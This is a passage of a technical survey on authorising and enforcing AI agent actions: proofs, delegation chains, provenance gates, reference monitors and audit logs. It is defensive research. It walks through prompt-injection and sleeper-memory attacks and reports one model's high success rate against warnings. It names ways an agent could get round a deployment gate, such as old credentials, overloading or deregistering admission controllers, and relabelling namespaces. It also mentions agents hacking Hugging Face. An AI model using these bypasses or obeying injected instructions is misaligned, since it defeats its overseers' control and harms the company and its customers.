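A build with passing tests, no vulnerabilities, two approvals and no waiver gives 0 + 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so it satisfies the policy. With only one approval, the last term is 1 × 1, so the sum is 1. Because no term can be negative, the sum avoids the weakness that He and Yu found in gates that add up a score.

Many proof systems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, so the squares of nonzero numbers can add up to zero. With a limit of 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 5 counts as zero. A practical compiler therefore needs a different encoding or a proof system that works with ordinary integers. Gabbay presents his simple translation as a specification for such a compiler to preserve.

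Some conditions require a calculation, and the agent then has to supply the steps. Gabbay uses powers as an example. To prove that 2² = 4, the agent fills in a table in which each column refers to the one it builds on:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Previous column | 1 (unused) | 1 | 2 |

The constraints check that column 3 has the same base as column 2, an exponent one higher and a result twice as large. A table with column 3 alone would contain a true statement but fail the check, because the step that statement depends on is missing. For a release, an agent must likewise show how a claim follows from the data, even when the claim is true.

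### From equations to a short proof

Proof systems let the verifier make a few checks instead of inspecting every row and column. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is not zero everywhere has at most 1,000 roots. If the system tests a random point from about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers, the chance that a false claim passes is below one in 10⁷³. The system picks the point after the prover has committed to its data, so the prover can't adapt the data to that point.

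In Gabbay's scheme, a release would then go as follows:

1. The company writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler translates it into constraints.
2. The agent, or software working for it, finds data that satisfies the constraints and produces a proof.
3. The agent sends the hub a certificate containing the policy's identifier, the proposed action, the public data, the proof, and identifiers for the verification key and the proof system's settings.
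4. The hub checks the proof with the approved verification key and refuses the action if the check fails.

The hub never has to trust the agent or see its private data. But the verification key is a trust anchor, because it determines which constraints the hub checks. An agent that could swap in the key for a weaker policy would pass with a valid proof. Gabbay reports no running times and leaves benchmarks to future work.

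### A prototype with measured costs

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, report a working prototype for a similar purpose, first released in July. The agent sends a gateway a public statement containing its identifier, a digest of its plan, a nonce and a time. The accompanying proof is meant to establish three things without revealing the private data:

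- The prover knows the secret behind the agent's identifier.
- The plan has the stated digest.
- The plan and the agent's private attributes, such as its permissions, satisfy the policy.

The gateway keeps its own list of used nonces, outside the proof.

Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the private data took an average of 62 milliseconds, producing the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes long. These times include starting a new program for each operation, so they overstate the cryptographic work. They also cover only one small policy. A more complicated policy would take longer to prove, but the checking time should stay about the same.

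The whole proof used only 531 constraints, which seems too few for the second claim. The prototype uses SHA-256 for the plan digest, and computing SHA-256 inside this kind of proof normally takes tens of thousands of constraints. The prototype therefore probably computes the digest outside the proof. If nothing else links the digest to the proof, a dishonest agent could satisfy the policy with one plan and attach the digest of another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández note that nobody has independently audited the prototype's constraints.

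The prototype uses Groth16, a proof system that needs a one-time set-up for each set of constraints. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that set-up could forge proofs, so the agent must have no part in it. Unlike the full design, the prototype does not cover the circumstances of a request in its proofs, such as the state of the target system, or name a policy version in its public statement.

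Even in the full design, a valid proof shows only that the agent's stated request satisfies the policy. The agent's software could still execute a different request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that closing this gap requires a trust anchor that operates at the moment of execution, such as a TEE. The payment company could therefore use a proof to establish that an action is permitted and an attested program to carry out exactly that action, but only after verifying both the proof and the program's attestation.

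### Why the policy and its inputs remain weak

A proof applies to the compiled policy, which may differ from what the company intended. Suppose the company wants two different engineers to approve each release, but the formula only counts approvals. One engineer could then approve twice, and the proof would still be valid. A bug in the compiler could have the same effect even if the formula were right. Gabbay calls the difference between the written condition and the real requirement the "specification gap", and considers it a governance problem that mathematics alone cannot solve.

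Mistakes in the policy may also be slow to correct. In the prototype, the policy is part of the constraints, so changing it means recompiling them, and Groth16 then needs a new set-up. By contrast, an administrator can change one of the hub's Cedar rules by editing a text file.

False inputs are an equally serious problem. In Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's formal relation, the agent's private attributes appear only in the policy condition, and no issuer's signature ties them to the agent. Read literally, the relation lets an agent choose whatever attributes the policy requires and produce a valid proof that they satisfy it. The payment company's equation has the same weakness if the agent supplies *p* = 1 itself. To fix this, either the proof would also have to verify the test system's signature on *p*, which adds many constraints, or the hub would have to get *p* directly from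 the test system.

Even a signed input may be false. Allen and colleagues note that when a program fetches a weather report from the web, a trusted computer can prove which site the report came from, but not that it is accurate.

A succinct proof adds little to the payment company's ordinary releases, because the hub can apply its policy directly to the signed statements it receives. A proof becomes useful when the verifier must not see the underlying facts. A bank might require evidence that every critical vulnerability in the payment service has a fix, while the company refuses to disclose the list of vulnerabilities. If the scanner's signature on the list is checked inside the proof, the bank could confirm the claim without reading the list, though it would still depend on the scanner to have found every vulnerability.

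## Authority passed between agents and influence from untrusted inputs

Several agents may share the work on one release. Suppose an engineer at the payment company asks a coordinating agent to fix the double charges. The coordinator assigns the code change to a coding agent and the deployment to a release agent run by an outside firm. When the release agent contacts the hub, it is two steps removed from the engineer, so the hub has to establish that the engineer's authority reached this agent and that nobody along the way added to it.

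Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to each other through Agent2Agent (A2A). *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them, and notes that A2A agents declare their own identities without proof.

### What the verifier checks at each link

A delegation token is a signed statement that passes some of one party's authority to another. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain of tokens by three conditions:

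- A human issues the first token.
- The recipient of each token issues the next one.
- Each token after the first contains the digest of the token before it.

The digests stop anyone from moving a token into another chain, but the verifier also needs a rule for how much each token may grant. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, require a delegated token to keep the same action and resource and never to exceed its parent's limits. The values here are illustrative:

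| | Coordinator's token | Release agent's token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | deploy | deploy | same |
| Resource | payment servers | payment servers | same |
| Permitted uses | 2 | 1 | no more than the parent |
| Expiry | 12:30 | 12:10 | no later than the parent |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | fewer than the parent |

The verifier works back from the release agent's token. At each link it checks the delegator's signature, compares the token's limits with a copy of the parent's limits, and looks for a revocation. It then checks the first token against the key of the policy engine that issued it, which is the trust anchor in this design. The verifier repeats these checks every time instead of reusing an earlier result, so revoking the coordinator's token also stops the release agent.

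Prakash's design also lets an agent narrow the permitted actions when it delegates. The first block of a token sets the maximum authority, and each delegating agent adds a block signed with its own key. An agent can add a block without contacting the original issuer, but a block that widens the authority fails verification. With OAuth, the usual system for granting access between online services, only the central server can narrow a permission. Macaroons, an older kind of token, let the holder add limits, but checking one requires the secret key, so every verifier could also forge one.

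Prakash's prototype rejected all 600 attempted attacks across six categories. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals agree on preserving the delegation chain, narrowing authority at each step and tying it to a task, but describes this agreement as an intuition shared by a few sources. Nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough that machines can enforce it and users can understand it, since even "deploy to the payment servers" doesn't specify which build to deploy.

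### A signed record for each output

An agent receives its delegation token before it does the work, so the token cannot show what the agent produced. Liu and Yu's signed output record covers both the output and the path of delegation. Besides the digest, nonce and expiry described earlier, it states the agent's place in that path. The deployer, which is the service that hosts the agent, signs all of these fields:

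| Field | Content | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reference | the record of the agent that delegated the task | the parent is in the path and matches the reference |
| Ancestry depth | the declared length of the path | the number of records presented is the same |
| Output digest | SHA-256 of the released bytes | the bytes received give the same digest |
| Nonce | a fresh 128-bit number | no accepted record has used it |
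| Validity interval | times of creation and expiry | the record is current |

If someone withholds the start of a path to hide who ordered a release, the number of remaining records won't match the declared ancestry depth, which shows that records are missing.

Liu and Yu compare three ways to prove the link to the parent. In a signed linked list, the child's deployer signs a digest of the parent's record. In a Merkle variant, it signs one digest computed over all the earlier records. In the co-signed design, the parent's and child's deployers both sign the link. All three detect a removed, moved or altered record as long as the keys stay secret, but they differ after a theft:

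| Stolen key | Attack | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | claim an arbitrary parent at another deployer | accepted | rejected |
| One deployer's | rewrite that deployer's own records at the end of a path | accepted | accepted |
| Parent's and child's | forge the link between them | accepted | accepted |

With a linked list, a thief who steals the outside firm's key can make a malicious release look like the payment company's order just by copying the digest of a visible record from the coordinator. With the co-signed design, the thief would also need the payment company's signature, but any delegation to another deployer fails if the parent's deployer is offline.

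The prototype rejected all 27,000 altered paths and records in its tests. Liu and Yu chose the alterations themselves, so they describe this as a check that the program follows its specification. In a live test, a parent agent found a child agent over A2A, the child called an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the output. All 30 co-signed tasks passed. When Liu and Yu simulated a stolen child key, the linked list accepted the false claim, but the co-signed design rejected it.

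A task took 813.1 milliseconds on average with co-signing and 770.8 without any evidence. The linked list averaged 826.2 despite needing less cryptography, so some of these differences are probably ordinary variation in running time. In another test, on AWS machines in three data-centre zones, all 1,000 co-signed paths verified. Creating the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.015. These times exclude encrypted connections and the language model.

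### When every credential is valid

All of these checks can pass while an agent follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose the release agent reads a bug report and obeys a hidden instruction in it to deploy a build that copies customer details to an outside address. The agent has a genuine key, its delegation covers deployments to the payment servers, and its output record is accurate. Liu and Yu's checks verify the output's integrity and origin, but not its safety. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Narrow delegation limits the damage, but the agent can still misuse the authority it has.

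Harm may occur long after the attacker's last contact with an agent. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, study agents such as OpenClaw that run continuously and keep memories, skills and scheduled jobs. In their main example, an attacker emails the agent a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address the attacker controls. The agent saves a summary that includes the address. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this restriction doesn't stop the attack because the owner asked for the job.

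OpenClaw puts a warning around untrusted content in the model's input. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed advanced model this warning, the saved note and the owner's request. The model scheduled the attacker's version of the job in 19 of 20 trials. This small test covers one model and one attack, but it gives little reason to rely on warnings.

### Source labels and the owner's attestation

Maloyan and Namiot therefore propose a provenance gate outside the model. Every item that reaches the agent gets a source label consisting of the channel, the sender and the device. The owner decides which combinations of sender and device to trust, and these define the trusted set *T*. Anything the agent derives from several items inherits all their labels:

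Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ)).

Here τ(b) is the set of labels that item *b* received at its source, and Π(b) is the set it has accumulated. Summarising an email does not remove the sender's label. The model's request to use a tool also inherits the labels of everything in its context, so the model cannot remove a label by rephrasing the text.

For an action α, let Π(α) be the combined labels of everything that may have influenced it. If Π(α) ⊆ *T*, every source is trusted and the action can proceed. Otherwise the gate requires a one-time attestation from the owner,

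g = (digest, nonce, expiry, issuer).

The digest covers the action's type, details and target, the items that influenced it, and the owner's device. The gate also refuses any action whose type it doesn't recognise or whose influences it cannot list.

In the health-check example, the gate would work as follows:

1. The email arrives with the attacker's label, and the saved summary inherits it.
2. The owner's request arrives with a trusted label.
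3. The agent reads the request and the summary, then writes the scheduling call, which inherits both labels.
4. The gate finds the attacker's label in Π(α) and refuses the call.
5. The job can run only if the owner approves the full action, including the web address, on a separate device.

If the owner approves the job at 12:00 and the approval expires at 12:05, the gate accepts that exact job once before then. A different address would change the digest, and a second identical job would need a new nonce. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge a remaining risk that the owner might approve the job without noticing the strange address.

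They prove that every action the gate permits has either only trusted sources or a fresh attestation for that exact action. The proof depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every read and write of the agent's material passes one of ten checkpoints | a skill could act without triggering the gate |
| The receiving software sets source labels, and the model cannot edit them | an attacker's text could get the owner's label |
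| The gate lists everything that influenced an action, or refuses it | an untrusted source could go unnoticed |
| Attestations arrive only through a hardware-protected channel closed to the model | the agent could approve its own action |
| The software running the agent verifies who issued each attestation | an attacker could impersonate the owner |
| Nonces are unique, and the record of used ones is permanent and handles simultaneous requests in turn | one attestation could permit two actions |
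| The digest resists collisions, and the same details always produce the same bytes | an attestation could match a different action |

The first assumption is especially hard to satisfy because it covers files, memory, skills, schedules and network traffic. The prototype implements five of the ten checkpoints, all for the scheduling example. It passes 42 tests, though 13 of them only confirm that the relevant OpenClaw code exists. In the other tests, the gate blocks the attacker's job and permits one that only the owner influenced. Maloyan and Namiot leave it to a later study to measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work is lost.

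A lot of work could be lost because the gate counts everything that has been in the model's context during a session as an influence. Once the payment company's agent has read an outsider's bug report, every later release in that session needs the owner's attestation, even if it is unrelated to the report. Approvers who see that many requests are likely to read them less carefully.

### Fewer interruptions, weaker coverage

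Suresh and Gao reduce refusals by checking only the details that matter most, such as the recipient of a payment. Their gate rejects a recipient whose only source is untrusted content, but accepts one that the user also named. On two standard sets of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the gate reduced the attacks' success rate for both models tested. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell to zero. Each test ran only once, and the protection depends on the company labelling its sources correctly.

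Such checks can also misjudge ordinary work. An engineer may want the agent to use a server address from a supplier's email, and the agent may write the address in a different form. *AGATE* (2026), which also combines authorisation with the source of data, identifies both legitimate reuse and rewritten details as difficult cases for content-based checks.

Another option is to require more trust for riskier actions. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) lets an agent act on external content when it is only reading, but requires the user's confirmation for purchases, use of credentials and other actions with lasting effects. A summary of several memories gets the trust level of its least trusted source.

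*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) has a planner list the permitted tools, and the permitted source of each detail, before the agent reads anything beyond the user's request. The planner sees only that request, so a hidden instruction elsewhere cannot influence the list. This protection weakens when the user asks the agent to carry out whatever an email says. The planner can still restrict the agent to certain tools, but the email's contents determine how the agent uses them.

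### What an agent certificate covers

An agent certificate is used to check whether the agent itself has changed. The certificate in Zhou (2026), *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, names the approved model and contains a digest of the agent's tools, including their versions, code and permissions. The verifier recomputes the digest when the agent requests access. Suppose the payment company certified an agent to write code and run tests, and the agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The digest no longer matches, so the agent loses access until someone issues a new certificate. For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only the published description, so the supplier can change the code without invalidating the certificate.

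*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* measured how much such checks help. The researchers ran each attack in five wordings on five language models, with three repetitions. The table gives the share of attacks stopped before and after they added checks of the agent's identity, certificate and configuration:

| Attack | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the approved model | 0% | 100% |
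| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

The checks made no real difference to attacks that used hidden instructions. Whether those attacks failed depended on the model. Two models stopped none of them, and another stopped 93 percent. The results for altered configurations assume an honest host, because the released version of the system relies on the calling agent's host to report what it runs. Hardware attestation can make that report more trustworthy. Zhou's system similarly prevents tool changes but can only trace hidden instructions afterwards, from its signed records.

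Zhou also tests whether an agent ran its declared model by replaying recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If *n* randomly chosen replays all match closely enough, the share of requests on which a substitute would give a noticeably different answer is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n).

If 100 replays all match, ε is about 4.5 percent at 99 percent confidence. The method suits some models better than others because some vary more between repeated runs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169.

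If nobody can verify one agent by replay, that limits what replay can show about the rest of the chain. For example, if the coordinator secretly runs another model, a successful replay of the release agent shows only that the release agent processed the coordinator's output faithfully.

A company needs a certificate check to cover altered agents and a provenance gate to cover untrusted inputs, because Maloyan and Namiot's gate treats the model itself as trusted. If someone swapped the release agent's model during a session that contained only the engineer's instructions, every source would be labeled trusted, and the gate would permit a harmful deployment.

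## Enforcement at the point where the action takes effect

Attestations, approvals and provenance checks can only stop an action that goes through the program enforcing them. Suppose the deployment hub refuses the payment build because the build has only one of the two required approvals. The agent then finds an old cloud password on its test machine and uses it to install the build directly on the payment servers. The hub's keys, policy and log are intact, but the install request never went through the hub. An agent told to get the fix live might do this without an attacker's involvement, treating the password as another way to finish the task.

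### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to write and run programs on the same computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether that program's user has permission. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions:

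- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, including attempts by the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be confident it is correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) turned the second condition into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

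A release gate meets the first condition if it passes the earlier tests for an external trust anchor. The third condition is easier to meet if the gate does little more than verify signatures, apply the policy and record used approvals. A language model that judged requests would fail that condition, because nobody can yet analyse one well enough to show that its decisions are correct.

Complete mediation is usually the hardest condition to meet, because a live system can be changed in many ways. The payment company might find these:

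| Route to the payment servers | Why the hub misses it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud password left on a test machine | the cloud provider accepts it without consulting the hub | revoke the password and let only the hub's account deploy |
| A service that installs whatever is on the main branch | the agent only pushes code, and the service deploys it | make the service require the hub's decision |
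| A remote login on a server | the agent can edit files without requesting a deployment | remove the agent's login |
| A settings store that the payment program reads | the program's behaviour changes but its digest does not | treat changes to the settings as releases |

The second route resembles a weakness Anderson described in operating systems of the time. Many of these systems checked what users' programs tried to access but not what the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, accessed on their behalf. An attacker could therefore obtain forbidden data by getting the supervisor to fetch it.

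To find these routes, the company should start by listing every account that has permission to change the servers, then check whether the agent can use each one, directly or through another service. If the servers accept changes only from the hub's account, a forgotten password for another account cannot be used to change them. Most companies also keep an emergency account for when the hub is down. That account bypasses the hub, so its credential needs to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as on a hardware key in a safe.

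A release gate governs only actions that pass through it, and the actions OpenAI's agents took to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not pass through one. The agents exploited software flaws and used publicly exposed credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

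### Who holds the production credential

When Salfeld-Nebgen's hub permits a deployment, it can either carry out the deployment itself or give the agent a signed token for it. With a token, the agent briefly holds something that the payment servers would accept, which never happens when the hub carries out the deployment.

The token is a form of capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's authority over the object it names. Anyone who copies such a ticket can use it, so the damage depends on what the ticket permits:

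| What the attacker controls | If the hub deploys | If the agent gets a token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after the hub has approved a build | can trigger only that deployment | can use the token for whatever it permits |
| A stolen token for one build, one group of servers and one use | no such token exists | can deploy that build once before the token expires |
| A stolen ten-minute token for "deploy to the payment servers" | no such token exists | can deploy any build, repeatedly, for ten minutes |
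| The hub itself | can deploy anything that the hub's account permits | can issue tokens for anything that the hub may authorise |

A thief with the narrow token gains little, because the company has already approved that deployment. The thief could still run it at a bad time, such as during another team's release. The broad token is almost as useful to a thief as a password, although it expires sooner.

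Some systems require a token's holder to prove that it also has a private key. This stops a thief who has copied only the token, but it doesn't stop a manipulated agent, because the agent has both.

Narrow tokens also need a recipient that can check them. Cloud credentials typically limit which operations the holder can perform on which resources, but do not restrict the holder to a build with a particular digest. The company would therefore need a deployment service that checks the narrow token and then makes the change with its own, broader credential. Because that service holds the production credential, as the hub does in the first design, it must also meet Anderson's three conditions.

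Having the hub deploy production releases is usually safer, but it makes the hub a more valuable target. The company can limit the damage from a break-in by running a separate hub for each important system, so that the payment hub's account cannot change the login service. Like Agent Step-Up, the hub must also run the request it approved, or the agent could direct the hub's credential at any server the hub can reach.

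### The final recheck

Either design can leave time between the decision and its effect. Suppose the company uses tokens and a separate deployment service:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The hub finds two approvals, permits the deployment and issues a token that expires at 12:10:00. |
| 12:01:00 | The agent submits the token, and the deployment waits behind another team's release. |
| 12:02:30 | An engineer notices that the fix discards some foreign-currency refunds, and withdraws her approval. |
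| 12:04:00 | The deployment service verifies the token's signature and expiry, then installs the build. |

Withdrawing the approval changed a record in the code-review system but not the token, so the deployment service accepted a genuine token for a deployment that no longer had enough approvals.

The last check that Koch requires just before the effect would have caught this. At 12:04:00, the deployment service would go through it in this order:

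1. **Artifact digest.** It computes the digest of the build it is about to install and compares it with the digest in the hub's decision. A substituted build fails.
2. **Policy digest.** It compares the digest of the current policy with the one under which the hub decided. If the company has since raised the minimum test coverage from 80 to 95 percent, the digests differ and the old decision no longer counts.
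3. **Revocation.** It asks the review system whether both approvals still stand, and confirms that the agent may still deploy. Here it finds only one approval and refuses.
4. **Single use.** It confirms that nobody has used the decision before, and marks it as used.
5. **Scope.** It compares the requested action and servers with those in the decision, so that permission to deploy to the test servers cannot be used on the payment servers.

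To prevent double use, the service must perform all five checks and mark the decision as used in a single atomic step. If it marked the decision as used and then found that the server was wrong, a faulty request would use up a valid approval, and an attacker could exploit this to block urgent fixes.

The recheck only confirms that the hub's earlier decision still applies. It can be fast because it does not repeat the hub's evaluation of the evidence. If the policy has changed, the request goes back to the hub for a new decision.

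Revocation status is the hardest of the five to keep current because another system usually stores it. If the deployment service downloads a list of withdrawn approvals once a minute, it can miss a withdrawal for up to a minute. Querying the review system directly shortens the delay, but an engineer could still withdraw her approval just after the system responds. The company can avoid this by recording withdrawals and used decisions in the same database, and starting a deployment only after the decision is recorded there as used. The service then refuses to deploy if a withdrawal was recorded first, and the company has to stop or reverse the deployment if the withdrawal was recorded later.

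Large deployments need more than one recheck. If the company updates 50 servers in groups of ten over an hour, a check at the start can't detect that an approval was withdrawn 20 minutes later. Checking again before each group prevents the update from reaching groups that hadn't started when the approval was withdrawn.

### Execution finality

*Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) extends this approach to agents on attested hardware. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF. In November 2026, the IETF's page for the *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* working group listed it as a related draft, not as one of the group's own documents, and showed one intellectual property disclosure for it.

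Because a machine's attestation stays accurate even when a manipulated agent on it proposes a harmful deployment, Das separates trust in the machine from permission for each action. His design has three main steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, which Das calls a Candidate Act. Software can inspect, queue or sign it, but it cannot yet affect anything outside.
2. A validator considers the machine's attestation result together with the action and the policy. If all are acceptable, the validator signs a short-lived Execution Handle containing a digest of the action.
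3. A Finality Sink, which is the point where the action would first take effect, verifies the handle before letting the action through. This could be a gateway, a database or a cloud provider's control system.

The agent can carry the handle to the sink, or the sink can ask the validator for a decision when the action arrives.

Version 01 of the draft specifies a small test in which an agent asks to transfer $100. The gateway, which is the only route to the payment service, computes the digest from the request it received. It then checks that the handle has a valid signature and an accepted format, is addressed to this gateway, has not expired, and matches both the transaction and the digest. It also checks that the handle's nonce is unused, and marks it as used in the same step that forwards the request. If the agent changes the amount from $100 to $100,000, the digest no longer matches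 and the gateway refuses the request.

This test is less complete than Koch's recheck because the gateway does not check for revocations and the handle contains no policy digest, although Das includes a policy reference in his more general description. If the agent carries the handle, an approval withdrawn after the validator signs would therefore still count until the handle expires. The other arrangement suits releases better because the validator can look up current approvals when the action arrives.

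The attestation can also be out of date. Das lets the validator reuse a stored attestation result where the policy permits, because checking the hardware again for every action would be slow. A company that reuses results needs to set a maximum age for those it accepts for a production release.

One of Das's examples is a request to deploy an image called "model-service-v4". The payment company should identify the image by its digest, so that the handle covers the software and not just its name.

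Version 01 lists ten test cases and explains how to measure delays, but Das does not claim to have published working code or results. The draft had reached version 04 by 10 September. Das acknowledges that the design fails if an attacker can cause the same effect without going through the Finality Sink.

### Admission controllers

Companies already use a simpler form of this enforcement in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of servers. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers built from stored images. When someone asks to create a pod, the cluster's central interface passes the request to admission controllers, which can reject it before the pod starts. A controller can require a valid signature on every image.

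Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, tested such a policy on AI models, using the policy engine Kyverno. His cluster accepts a model only if it meets four conditions:

- The image comes from the internal registry, and the request names it by digest.
- The operator's key has signed the image.
- The image has a bill of materials, also signed with the operator's key.
- The bill of materials declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

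The cluster refused a correctly signed model because its bill of materials declared a different licence, GPL version 3. Every test run includes one pod that the cluster must admit and six that it must refuse, each for a particular reason. Mikhalev also reports that, until 20 October, the supposedly isolated environment had a way out through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

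Koch notes that admission controllers normally check a request against cluster policy, and do not determine whether the evidence was sufficient or what a human approval covered. The payment company could have the hub sign a decision that includes the image's digest, and have the controller require that signed decision. An agent that found another way to request a pod would then still need the hub's permission. The controller would also have to perform the final recheck, because the signature on an old decision would still be valid.

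The company also has to choose what happens when the policy engine doesn't respond. Kubernetes has a setting for this with two values:

| Setting | When the policy engine is unavailable | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | the cluster refuses the request | an outage can block urgent fixes and replacements for crashed pods |
| Ignore | the cluster skips the check | an unsigned image can start |

Under "Ignore", an agent can switch off signature checking by overloading or stopping the policy engine. "Fail" is the better choice for the payment servers, and Das likewise expects systems with serious consequences to refuse when the check is unavailable. With "Fail", the company needs several copies of the policy engine so that one crash does not stop all deployments.

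The "Fail" setting can also prevent a broken policy engine from restarting, because the engine's new pods must pass a check that it can't perform while it is down. Operators therefore often exempt the engine and essential system services, usually by namespace, a named section of the cluster. An agent that can create pods in an exempt namespace can run unsigned images there. If the exemption depends on a label, an agent that can edit namespace labels can exempt its own namespace.

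Some changes never trigger an image check. An agent with permission to run commands inside an existing container can alter the running program without creating a pod. Someone with access to a server's files can add a static pod, which the server starts from a local file even if the admission controller would refuse it. Kubernetes also does not send these external controllers changes to their own registration for approval, so that a faulty one cannot block its own removal. An agent with administrator rights could therefore delete the registration and then deploy an unsigned image, so the company has to withhold those rights through the cluster's ordinary permissions.

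## Public logs and receipts: proving afterwards what was released

An agent with enough access to switch off an admission controller might also be able to delete the log entries that show it, and so could the company's own staff. Suppose the bank that relies on the payment service asks which builds ran there in September, and the company sends a file from its log server. The file may be accurate, but the bank can't tell whether somebody left out a deployment. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, raises this objection to central logging services, whose operators can silently alter or omit entries.

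The bank needs evidence, outside the company's control, of what the log contained at an earlier time. Signing each entry does not provide this, because a company that holds the signing key can sign a new version of an entry and discard the original. It can also delete an entry, which leaves no invalid signature for the bank to find.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain links each entry to everything before it. Writing eᵢ for entry number i, H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the log computes

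cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Changing entry 40 changes c₄₀ and every later value. If the bank saved c₁₀₀ on 1 October, the company can't alter any of the first 100 entries without failing the bank's next check. But if nobody outside the company saved a value, the company can edit entry 40 and recompute the rest of the chain in a moment.

A chain is also slow to check. To prove that the first of a million entries belongs to the chain, the company has to supply data for all the later ones. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the proof much shorter. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the version that many public logs use. The log hashes each record with a byte of value 0 in front. It then hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes with a byte of value 1 in front, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. The different first bytes prevent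 anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

With seven release records, the tree contains these hashes:

| Hash | Computed from |
|---|---|
| h₁ to h₇ | one record each |
| h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄ and h₅₋₆ | two neighbouring record hashes |
| h₁₋₄ | h₁₋₂ and h₃₋₄ |
| h₅₋₇ | h₅₋₆ and h₇ |
| h₁₋₇, the root | h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₇ |

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

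Suppose the bank has the signed root and wants to confirm that the log contains record 4, a deployment of the payment service. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of h₃, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₇. The bank then takes these steps:

1. It hashes the record to get h₄.
2. It combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₋₄.
3. It combines h₁₋₂ with h₃₋₄ to get h₁₋₄.
4. It combines h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₇ and compares the result with the signed root.

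If the two match, the record is in the log, because the operator can't feasibly find hashes that would make a missing record pass. The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more.

The bank also needs to know that nobody has rewritten older records since its last visit. Suppose it saved the root h₁₋₆ when the log had six records. For a consistency proof, the operator sends h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇, and the bank checks two equations:

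H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆) = the saved root,

H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ H(1 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇)) = the current root.

Both equations use the same h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₆, so the first six records must be the same in both trees. If the company had edited record 2, the current tree would contain a different h₁₋₄, and no single value of h₁₋₄ would satisfy both equations. A consistency proof for 1,048,576 records needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, according to the limit that Laurie and colleagues give. The bank can check the proof without seeing the records.

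### Split histories and witnesses

An operator can still deceive readers by keeping two trees. Suppose the company's deployment service sees a tree that includes a secret build, while the bank sees one without it. Each tree only grows, so every inclusion and consistency proof passes. The two readers would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their auditing methods, and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms exist.

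A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old one and signs the new root only if the proof passes. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. According to transparency.dev, witnesses working together protect against split views by keeping all of a log's users on one consistent history.

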